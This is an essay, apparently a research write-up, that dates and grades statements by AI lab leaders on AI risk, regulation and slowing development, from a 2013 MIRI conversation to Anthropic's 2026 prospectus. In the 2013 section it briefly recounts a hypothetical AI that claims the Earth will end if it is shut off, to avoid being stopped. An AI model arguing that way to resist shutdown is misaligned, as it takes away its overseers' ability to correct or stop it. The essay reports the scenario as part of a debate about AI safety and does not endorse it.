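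Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that don't hold themselves back in the same way, according to Yeni Şafak. So it presented slowing down alone as a business risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would on its own let in outside evaluators, but would take the other steps towards pacing only if the whole industry did. He also found that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Amodei had given AI's role in building its successors as a reason to slow down, so Anthropic was asking for limits on what, on thezvi's reading, it told investors it had to achieve. These positions are compatible if the limits apply to everyone, but much harder to reconcile otherwise.

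The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. That disclosure came a month before Amodei's essay of 30 November announced a six-week delay, so a careful record would list the two delays separately unless a later document shows that they were the same decision. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns about what might happen. It says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also says that it may discover a dangerous ability only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

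The passages on revenue show why delay would be costly for Anthropic. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, adds that Anthropic said new models drive usage and that steady, overlapping releases are a normal part of staying at the frontier. Most of Anthropic's income rises and falls with usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed.

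A coordinated six-month slowdown would cost Anthropic far less revenue than a unilateral delay of the same length. Customers tend to move to the newest model, and if no lab had a newer one, most would probably keep using what they had. The danger to Anthropic is that a rival releases something better during the halt. It doesn't follow, then, that a six-month halt would cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue.

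### Why a prospectus is better evidence than a speech

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out an important fact it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care. American law gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. The head of a private company faces no comparable liability for publishing an essay about the future of AI.

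This makes omissions informative too. If Anthropic had firmly decided to slow down alone, at a serious cost to its revenue, its lawyers would have had to tell investors. Thezvi found the opposite, which is stronger evidence of the company's plans that autumn than anything Amodei said in public.

However, investors sue over risks that a company hid, and hardly ever because it described too many, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, as saying that sprawling risk sections are common. Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" made headlines, but it is weak evidence of what the directors believe, because including it protected them and did them little harm. The sentence about slower capability gains is weak evidence too, since "could" commits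 the company to nothing. Statements of fact, such as the share of revenue from recent models, deserve the most trust.

Much of the early coverage drew on a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic said its governance could produce decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests and business performance". One Anthropic investor, Byron Deeter, complained that people were "just reacting to a draft", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. A researcher should also check any quotation from the draft against the final text, because investors can sue under section 11 only over the version in force when the shares were sold.

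OpenAI has no public prospectus yet and may not list until 2027, so nobody can compare what it says about slowing down with what it tells shareholders. Anthropic's critics have better documents to work with than OpenAI's critics, partly because Anthropic listed first.

### Was there ever a time without pressure?

There is good evidence that the labs were under pressure from the day they opened, so some people will object that all these dates are too late. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the company later said the nonprofit had received only about $130 million in donations. It had to compete with Google for researchers, and its tax filing for 2016 shows that it paid one of them, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million that year. In a May 2015 email to Musk that came out in their lawsuit, Altman wrote that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good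 for someone other than Google to do it first. Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars before it had a product.

Warnings could also be useful to a lab this early. Musk helped to fund OpenAI because he was afraid of what AI might do, and OpenAI hoped to hire researchers who shared that fear. A warning from 2015 may therefore have been self-interested even though the speaker had nothing to sell.

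The later dates are still useful despite the objection. A request to slow down in 2015 put no revenue at risk and broke no promise to an investor. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $17 billion every three months and had promised to spend hundreds of billions. But the objection does show that "before commercial pressure" is too vague without a specific kind of pressure. Readers can check a more specific claim, such as "before OpenAI had outside investors".

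### Choosing dates for each company

The safest practice is to test each statement against at least three dates, chosen separately for each company, and to report all the results. These are reasonable defaults:

| Company | Early date | Middle date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | January 2014: sale to Google | 30 November 2022: ChatGPT | April 2023: merger of Google's AI groups |
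| OpenAI | March 2019: for-profit arm | 30 November 2022: ChatGPT | October 2025: restructuring |
| Anthropic | 2021: founding | September 2023: Amazon's investment | June 2026: draft prospectus |
| xAI | 2023: founding | February 2026: takeover by SpaceX | June 2026: SpaceX's listing |
| Meta | 2013: AI lab opens in a listed company | 30 November 2022: ChatGPT | June 2025: $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, a data supplier |

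Altman's 2015 request for regulation and the Charter's promise to stop competing both came before all three of OpenAI's dates, and Amodei's call for a slowdown came after all three of Anthropic's. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy came after the first of the company's dates, six days before the second, and almost three years before the third, so anyone who calls it early or late should name the date they are using.

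## What lab leaders said before ChatGPT, 2013 to November 2022

Between 2013 and the release of ChatGPT, the people who ran or would later run the labs often said that AI was dangerous, and some asked for regulation, but they said very little about slowing down. Many of the early statements come from a small circle of people who read one another's drafts, so they are less independent than they may look in a list of quotations.

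### Amodei in October 2013

The oldest item in the dispute is a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Their visitors were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford post-doc in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published the transcript eleven weeks later, on 13 January. The date is therefore firm, but MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity and privacy, so it may not give the speakers' exact words.

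Astral Codex Ten cites Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) as evidence that Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity by AI before he worked in technology. He was, but he spends most of the full conversation arguing that Yudkowsky's fears are too strong.

Yudkowsky's main example was an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, fills the universe with smiley faces. Amodei thought this would be "a very strangely written AI". It would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to get them to smile, so he found it odd that its programmers would give it such a crude goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first fail in more ordinary ways, because an AI that works properly is somewhat more likely to be safe. He doubted that an AI had to be dangerous just because nobody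 could see exactly how its parts worked.

Elsewhere Amodei took the danger seriously. He said that an AI "seems dangerous to me" if its plans take into account how people will react to what it tells them. Yudkowsky then imagined an AI that predicts the Earth will end if anyone shuts it off. Amodei answered that people should shut it off anyway, unless they were very confident in its honesty and values.

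This is a risk warning (grade 1), but a weak one. It is good evidence that Amodei had thought hard about the problem when he had nothing to sell. It does not support Astral Codex Ten's claim that the lab leaders gave "the exact same warnings" then as now, because in 2013 Amodei was one of the sceptics.

The ideas about holding back in the transcript come from people other than Amodei. Karnofsky said that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with the government taking control. Anyone searching the transcript for early support for a slowdown could easily credit that remark to the wrong person. According to Amodei, who was one of the people trying to make science more honest, Yudkowsky had said that doing so might cause harm because it would speed up AI more than it would speed up safety work.

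One view Amodei expressed that day does fit his later statements. When Yudkowsky described a theory that nobody takes AI risk seriously now but everybody will once AI looks imminent, Amodei replied that he had offered that theory too. He also guessed that Google might take 10 or 20 years to build a machine that could see as well as a person. Someone with these views had little reason to ask for a slowdown in 2013.

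### Musk in 2014

In 2014, Elon Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX, and neither OpenAI nor xAI existed. That year he called AI "our biggest existential threat" in the same remarks as his line about "summoning the demon". He also said he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". Astral Codex Ten quotes these remarks but gives only the year. That is enough to show they predate both companies, although a full entry would need the original recording.

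The first part is a risk warning, and the second is a tentative call for rules (grade 2). A regulator could oversee a lab without slowing it, and Musk didn't call for more than oversight. He later attended an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico and agreed to give $10 million to the cause. The gift is better evidence of his sincerity than the remarks, because it cost him money.

### Dating Altman's two posts

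In early 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the early-stage start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He warned in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that SMI threatens humanity's existence, and asked governments to regulate it in *Machine intelligence, part 2*. People often quote the two posts as if they were one text, and Astral Codex Ten dates both to February 2015.

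Neither post is dated. In the first, Altman told readers that they could read the second "tomorrow", but he published it late. VentureBeat covered the second post on the day it appeared and said that the first had come out "last week". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), dated Friday 6 March, says that he wrote the second post "this week". The second post therefore almost certainly appeared between Monday 2 March and that Friday, and the first in the last week of February.

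The warning dates from late February 2015 and the request for rules from early March. An error of a few days doesn't change whether either came before or after any of the cut-off dates for OpenAI. The error matters mainly because it came from treating two documents as one, which may also lead a reader to miss that they belong in different grades.

The first post only warns of risk. Altman thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He thought an AI was less likely to be evil than to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without caring about them, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He said it was hard to have a strong opinion on whether such an AI was ten or a hundred years away, and that it might not be possible to survive it.

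At the end of the second post, Altman thanks seven people for reading drafts and singles out Amodei ("especially Dario"). The list also includes Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, who had met with Amodei and two others in October 2013. The acknowledgement shows that Amodei was thinking about AI regulation by early 2015, but not that he agreed with the proposals, since writers also thank readers who disagreed.

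### What "slow down the bad guys" asks for

Altman's best-known sentence on regulation is that "in an ideal world" it would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He gives his reason immediately afterwards, saying that what happens with the first superhuman machine intelligence will be very important. If the outcome depends on who builds it first, slowing one group helps another group win. A general slowdown would delay everyone and could leave the order unchanged, so it would not achieve what he wanted. Read alone, the half of the sentence about slowing down could be mistaken for an early call for a general slowdown.

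The rest of the post supports this reading. He wanted rules that offered protection with "minimal drag on innovation", though he accepted some drag. He treated slower progress as an objection he had to meet. He mentioned the worry that regulation would slow progress in the United States and let SMI appear somewhere else first, and answered that "a little bit of regulation" was unlikely to overcome the American lead. He also wanted to speed up the good guys by giving a lot of research funding to groups that followed the rules, especially those working on safety.

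His five proposals were:

- a way for governments to watch progress, including regular demonstrations by companies of what their systems can do;
- safeguards during development, such as keeping the work on computers with no network connection and having outsiders review some of the code;
- operating rules for the first SMI, which must not harm humanity or, apart from detecting rival systems, affect the world at all;
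- funding for groups that comply;
- a longer-term plan for living alongside SMI.

Two of these come closer to calling for a slowdown than the famous sentence does. Altman suggested, as one possible safeguard, that beyond a certain point self-improving software should need human intervention before each new round of improvement. That would slow the process, perhaps by a lot. Amodei asked Congress for something similar in 2026, a waiting period before a new model could be used to help build the next one.

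The third proposal would go further if a government took it literally. Altman wrote that "we currently don't know how to implement any of this", so a law requiring the first SMI to have the proposed property would forbid SMI until somebody learned how to build it that way. This is the strongest argument for putting the post in grade 3, as a conditional slowdown position.

But Altman never says that development should wait if the missing research isn't finished in time. He says that the research should start now, and he may have expected it to be finished in time because he thought SMI was probably still decades away. The post therefore stays at grade 2, with a note that one of its demands could have stopped development if a government had enforced it strictly.

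### What Altman told Musk in private

On 25 May 2015, less than three months after the second post, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he preferred that someone other than Google develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up.

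The public learned of such emails years later, through Musk's lawsuit and two posts OpenAI published in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives the same text and time for the May message. So the date is reliable, although both sides chose which emails to release.

The email is fairly good evidence that Altman's fear was real, or at least that he had thought about its implications. If he had written about extinction only to attract attention, he would have had little reason to wonder in private whether anyone could stop AI. But Musk was rich, had publicly called for oversight, and was the person Altman hoped to interest in a new lab, so the email isn't more credible just because it was private.

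The email also helps to explain why Altman didn't ask for a general slowdown in 2015. He thought stopping AI was practically impossible, and someone who believes that will probably look for another way to reduce the danger, whether or not stopping would be a good idea. Not asking for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that he wasn't afraid. Defenders can't use the email as evidence of early support for slowing down, because he rejects the idea in his second sentence.

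On intent, the email gives more support to the critics. In March Altman had told governments that the first SMI would matter enormously and that regulation should favour the good guys. By May he was proposing to build it himself, before Google did. He may have believed this was the safest course left. But from then on, his belief that AI was dangerous gave him a reason to hurry. He also had a personal interest in any rule that distinguished good developers from bad ones.

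He still expressed support for regulation in private, saying in the same email that the new lab would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". But a month later he was thinking about when to ask for it.

Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces an email from the court file, which Altman sent to Musk on 24 June 2015. Altman sets out the new lab's mission, says that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and mentions a "regulation letter" that the two had evidently discussed. He writes that the right plan is to wait until the lab is under way and then release the letter with a message to the effect that, "now that we are doing this", he has been thinking about what constraints the world needs. He offers to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replies, "Agree on all".

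A critic will say Altman held back a request to governments until it would make his own organisation look responsible. A more charitable reader can point out that people might listen more carefully to someone who was building AI, and Altman did expect more people to support the letter once it was out. Both explanations may be true. Either way, he chose the date for effect and planned to present an idea he had already published in March as a new one. So the date of a public statement can be a poor guide to when the speaker first believed it.

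That same month, Altman also spoke publicly about the danger at a conference run by Airbnb, as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. He said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but in the meantime "there'll be great companies". People still argue about whether this was a joke. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. The first remark is a risk warning, and the second is a call for research funding, which would not slow AI development.

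### How the founders wrote OpenAI's launch announcement

Emails from the weeks before OpenAI's launch in December 2015 show that the founders wanted their public message to attract researchers. Cofounder Greg Brockman told Musk that it was mostly important for the message to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. Musk thought winning over the general public was valuable too. He insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook were spending. Three days before the launch he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

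The announcement was a recruiting document, so it is not a neutral record of what the founders believed. It may still have been sincere, since idealistic researchers are easier to hire if the founders share their ideals.

Musk and Altman's public answer to the danger was to spread AI widely. At OpenAI's launch, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread". *Should AI Be Open*, an essay reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, quotes this remark and criticises the idea by imagining a world where atomic bombs are easy to make. The authorities send instructions to every household so that no single country can monopolise the weapon, and within a week both hemispheres have blown up.

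On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court file sent Musk the same essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its research chief, replied within a month of the launch that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. Everyone should share in the benefits, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science", even though sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting in the short term.

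OpenAI did not keep this entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a Wired fact-checker that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved the answer. The public would not have learned how much of the early openness was due to recruitment.

The plans for control changed as well. In June Altman had proposed that a five-person board decide how to use the technology whenever the right choice wasn't obvious. In November he wanted the lab's bylaws to require the board's consent before the lab released anything that might compromise "the safety of humanity". This rule would have given OpenAI a formal way to hold back its own work. The proposal falls short of unilateral delay (grade 5) because it described a power that nobody had yet used.

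OpenAI's founders worried more about DeepMind winning than about moving too fast. In February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and concluded that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. Sutskever later told Musk that he, too, worried that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to an exhibit in the index kept by Tech Emails.

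These emails make it hard to argue that OpenAI's leaders were only pretending in public to be afraid. They also show that the leaders responded to their fear by trying to move faster than a rival, seven years before ChatGPT and three years before OpenAI had outside investors.

### Zuckerberg's dissent, and statements from 2017 to 2022

Mark Zuckerberg was saying the opposite in public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an April 2016 email in which a New York Times reporter asked Musk's office to respond to several of Zuckerberg's remarks. Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical". He thought a huge danger from AI was far-fetched and much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence. He said machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up".

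This doesn't reach grade 1. It is useful evidence that a technology executive in those years could dismiss the danger and still hire researchers and run a large AI lab. It also makes Zuckerberg's refusal to join the calls of September 2026 look consistent with his earlier views. But the reporter was summarising for another person's staff, so anyone who wants to quote Zuckerberg should find the original interviews.

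In January 2017 a group of AI researchers and others published the Asilomar principles, named after the Californian conference where they had met. One principle, on races, says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Labs could agree on common standards and still work at full speed, so this is at most a call for rules. Attributing it to a particular lab leader requires a copy of the signatory list that shows that person's name and preferably a date.

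Amodei discussed the same problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast on 21 July 2017, when he worked on OpenAI's small safety team. He said that most of his work was technical, with "a little bit of strategy stuff" on how AI organisations could cooperate with one another and with policymakers. He thought people at the existing labs cared about safety, but asked whether that would still be true when many more organisations joined in, and whether the labs could get the newcomers to cooperate too. "My hope is that we can," he said. Astral Codex Ten calls cooperation his "solution", which makes it sound more definite than it was. The interview is only a risk warning, though a clearer one than he gave in 2013. Page Hedley, not Amodei, made the more specific proposal of an alliance of labs.

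In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success. This is the first conditional slowdown position in this record, and it carries more weight than anything an individual had said up to then because a company adopted it. In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were all working with OpenAI, published a paper on how competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. The paper put Amodei's 2017 worry in economic terms. Like most research papers, it did not commit OpenAI to any action.

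The DeepMind sources most worth checking are early interviews with Shane Legg, one of its founders, and a 2022 DeepMind podcast in which Hassabis is supposed to have talked about pausing as AI systems approach human level. If a transcript of the podcast confirms this, the remark would probably count as a conditional slowdown position from before ChatGPT and make Hassabis's support for pacing in 2026 look much less new. It shouldn't go in the table until someone has checked the wording, because people easily misremember remarks like this and the grades are meant to distinguish "we should pause" from "we might want to pause".

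### The earliest statement for each company

The table lists a person's earlier statements under the company that the person later led, with a note where this applies. Where a cell is empty, the company's leaders may have made statements that the table doesn't include, especially in the case of Google DeepMind. The two entries for unilateral delay, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and Anthropic's withholding of Claude, are provisional, because they depend on what the companies did and why.

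| Company | 1. Risk warning | 2. Call for rules | 3. Conditional slowdown position | 4. Present call for a slowdown | 5. Unilateral delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | | | | | |
| OpenAI | Late February 2015: Altman, before OpenAI | Early March 2015: Altman, before OpenAI | April 2018: the Charter | | 2019: GPT-2 |
| Anthropic | October 2013: Amodei, before Anthropic (weak); July 2017 (clearer) | | | | 2022: Claude |
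| xAI | 2014: Musk, before xAI | 2014: Musk, before xAI (tentative) | | | |
| Meta | | | | | |

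## From the 2023 pause letter to the end of 2025

Before ChatGPT, nobody who ran a lab, or would later run one, seems to have called for an immediate slowdown in AI development. Elon Musk did so in March 2023, when he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. None of the other four lab leaders signed. But in the five weeks before the letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote that slowing or even halting AI development might one day be right.

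### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked labs to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every major developer, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter makes a present call (grade 4) for a pause rather than a slowdown.

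The proposed pause was also narrower than many people thought. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that companies could keep selling their existing models and continue most of their research. It suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation in a training run, a detail missing from the letter. It also said it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure from competitors. This was the institute's guess about what the labs privately wanted, so it can't be recorded as any lab's position.

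The letter's page is dated 22 March, but the press began covering it on 28 and 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to the 29th. A careful entry would give both dates.

*Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reports more than 1,000 names on the pause letter. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists several of the best known, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded the institute that published the letter and led Anthropic's first large funding round, also signed. The list included three DeepMind employees, although TIME could not verify every signature.

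No OpenAI employee had signed the letter by 28 March. Altman's name briefly appeared on the list of signatories. The institute said the letter had leaked early and people had maliciously added false names, which probably explains why his was there. An old screenshot showing his name is therefore not evidence that he signed.

### Musk's signature and xAI

Musk had already founded a rival to OpenAI when he signed the pause letter. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) cites a Nevada filing that dates the company to 9 March, 13 days before the letter's earliest possible date. He may have started recruiting sooner, since a reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted a press report that he had been approaching researchers about an alternative to ChatGPT. On 24 March, Prakash's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (2023) relayed a report that ChatGPT's success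 had made Musk furious.

The public learned of the filing only on 14 April, more than two weeks after the letter, which is how the order of events got confused. IndustryWeek wrote that Musk had founded the company "despite recently calling for an overall pause", which makes it sound as if the letter came first. The letter also didn't call for an overall pause. ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* has the right order and describes the institute as Musk-funded. Silicon Republic relayed a Financial Times report that Musk was assembling a team and talking to investors. He announced xAI in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

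Musk did not break the terms of the pause by starting xAI, because the pause applied only to models stronger than GPT-4. The first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own published comparison. But the same limit meant the pause would have suited Musk, since it would have held back OpenAI and Google while xAI caught up.

Musk's earlier warnings count in his favour, because he had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports a remark from June 2023 that also helps his case. If he never expected the labs to stop, he can't have been relying on a pause to give xAI time. But he would also have had no reason to think that signing would require any sacrifice, so his statement, the only grade 4 statement by a lab leader in 2023, is weak evidence of what he was prepared to give up.

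### OpenAI's plan to slow down later

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, a month before the letter. He wrote that "at some point" it might be important for the leading developers to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Compute means computing power, and labs had been improving their models mainly by using more of it, so a limit on its growth would slow them down.

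He also thought it would probably be important for developers to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". Society might need the time to adapt, he wrote, even if the technical safety problems didn't require slowing down. He wanted public standards for when a lab should stop a training run, but he considered stopping AI forever neither possible nor desirable.

This is a conditional slowdown position (grade 3), but the condition is vague. Altman did not say how anyone would recognise a critical juncture or who would decide that one had arrived. The Future of Life Institute quoted his passage on compute in its letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI disagreed that the time to slow down had come.

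Some readers doubted that it ever would. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI to an oil company that does "normal oil company stuff" for decades while promising to get everything right at some indefinite point in the future. It also asked whether such a company might be lying. The same blog defended the lab leaders' record in 2026.

Before publishing his post, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time. Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* shows how the post changed by printing much of the draft beside the final text. It leaves out some passages at Altman's request.

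The sentence about slowing down at critical junctures is identical in Altman's draft and the published post. Soares had told Altman that the idea sounded nice in principle, but that the only plan he had heard was to keep releasing models and hope to learn something. Soares does not compare the two versions of the passage on compute, so we can't tell from his page when Altman wrote it.

Altman narrowed one promise between the draft and the final text. In the draft, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if releasing models began to do more harm than good, which Soares found too vague. In the final text, OpenAI would change its plans "around continuous deployment", which covers releases but not training. Altman also cut a sentence that followed his mention of the Charter's clause on not racing.

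In another edit, Altman moved slightly towards Soares's position by adding that safety progress needed to increase relative to capability progress. Soares had argued that safety research was so far behind that researchers would have many years of catching up to do even if capabilities stopped improving that day. A lab could meet Altman's condition by hiring more safety researchers, without slowing its work on capabilities.

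Soares concluded that Altman had reworded the post to allow for views like Soares's but hadn't changed his mind much. The comparison still helps OpenAI slightly, because the slowdown sentence was already in the draft Soares received. Altman therefore didn't add it in response to Soares's comments or the pause letter.

### Altman's reply to the letter

Altman answered the letter on 13 April, speaking by video at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with "parts of the thrust", according to Fox News, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety after it finished training GPT-4. But he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he complained it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. On 16 May he told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans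 to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

If that was true, OpenAI expected to do roughly what the letter asked without signing it. The wait doesn't count as a unilateral delay, because Altman did not say it was for safety. OpenAI may simply not have been ready.

Altman's refusal is also hard to explain by short-term self-interest. OpenAI had just released the strongest model in the world, and Google was still training its competitor, Gemini, so a six-month halt would probably have hurt Google more than OpenAI. Altman may have feared the precedent, or he may have sincerely thought the letter was badly drafted, as he said.

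### Did Anthropic think a pause made little sense in 2023?

Anthropic set out its position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two weeks before the date on the pause letter. It wrote that it "might prefer" AI to advance slowly enough for the transition to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. Anthropic stated this preference without requesting a slowdown.

The document goes further on what Anthropic would do if AI proved very hard to make safe. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control AI that is more capable than people, so nobody should build it, and Anthropic would try to prove this and warn others. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, people might instead put their efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". This is a conditional slowdown position, with a clearer condition than OpenAI's.

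Anthropic added that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so people should act as though they might be in it until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. Taken strictly, that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue development, and nobody could have met it in March 2023. Anthropic did not conclude that development should stop. It planned to promise that it would develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards, and its Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September.

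In his September 2026 essay, Amodei dismissed the idea of a 2023 pause. He compared studying the models of that time to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

Anthropic had published the main premise of that argument in March 2023. It wrote that many of its most serious concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems", and that excessive caution would leave careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier. Someone who believed this would have seen little use in stopping at GPT-4, so Amodei didn't make up the reason in 2026. But the document came out before the letter and does not reject a pause. His conclusion about 2023 remains a recollection until someone finds a statement he or Anthropic made about the letter that year. His interviews from that summer are the obvious place to look.

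People at the time had answers to his question about what anyone would do with the extra time. The Future of Life Institute wanted the labs to write common safety rules. Soares thought there were years of work to do on understanding how existing models function. Astral Codex Ten reported one researcher's view that racing ahead had made sense five years earlier, when there was "almost nothing worth experimenting on", but no longer did. Anthropic itself had trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research, so it clearly thought it could learn something from such a model.

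Amodei can reply that those models were good enough for developing methods but too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, and his essay makes this more limited claim. It is a reasonable argument against the pause, though not a conclusive one.

Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023 called for rules, not a slowdown. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply of AI chips, to require testing and auditing of new models, and to fund research into how to test them. Models would have to pass safety tests before the public could use them. A lab whose model failed would have to delay the release but could go on training, so the testimony is grade 2. In the 2026 essay, Amodei links to it as an example of his support for regulation, which is a fair description.

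In November, Amodei (2023) said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that "the most important thing to understand" about AI was how fast it was moving. He used this to explain why the risks were hard to measure and why Anthropic had written its policy. In 2026, the same statement would have sounded like a call to slow down.

### Hassabis and Zuckerberg in 2023

Hassabis urged caution in interviews but did not ask anyone to delay. In January 2023 he told TIME that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. In May he told a Wall Street Journal conference that he saw no reason for progress to slow and that it might even speed up, and he recommended developing AGI carefully and scientifically. These are risk warnings that come close to a slowdown position, because following the advice would probably slow development. But Hassabis did not say that anyone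 was going too fast for safety.

Zuckerberg has the thinnest record. In September 2023 he attended a closed meeting with senators, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Schumer said afterwards that everyone there had raised a hand. Raising a hand is the weakest sort of call for rules, and the evidence that Zuckerberg did so is Schumer's account. Musk, who was also there, told reporters that AI needed a referee.

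### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Musk and Zuckerberg did not.

The signatories did not ask anyone for a particular action, although "should be" sounds like a request. A lab could agree with the whole statement and change nothing, so it is a risk warning (grade 1). Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) teased Altman for signing such a short text after criticising the pause letter for its lack of nuance. His positions are less inconsistent than they seem, because a call to stop work needs to specify exactly which work to stop, while a warning can be true without that detail.

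The statement is the best evidence against the claim that the labs began warning of danger only recently. Three of the five leaders signed its warning of "extinction" more than three years before the calls of autumn 2026. It does not show that they spoke before commercial pressure began, because ChatGPT had been out for six months and Microsoft had already made its large investment in OpenAI.

### From licences to a light touch

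At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. The agency could take a licence away from a company that broke safety standards, and outside experts would audit the models. The following week, in a post mainly about international oversight, he and two colleagues suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast their models improved, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023).

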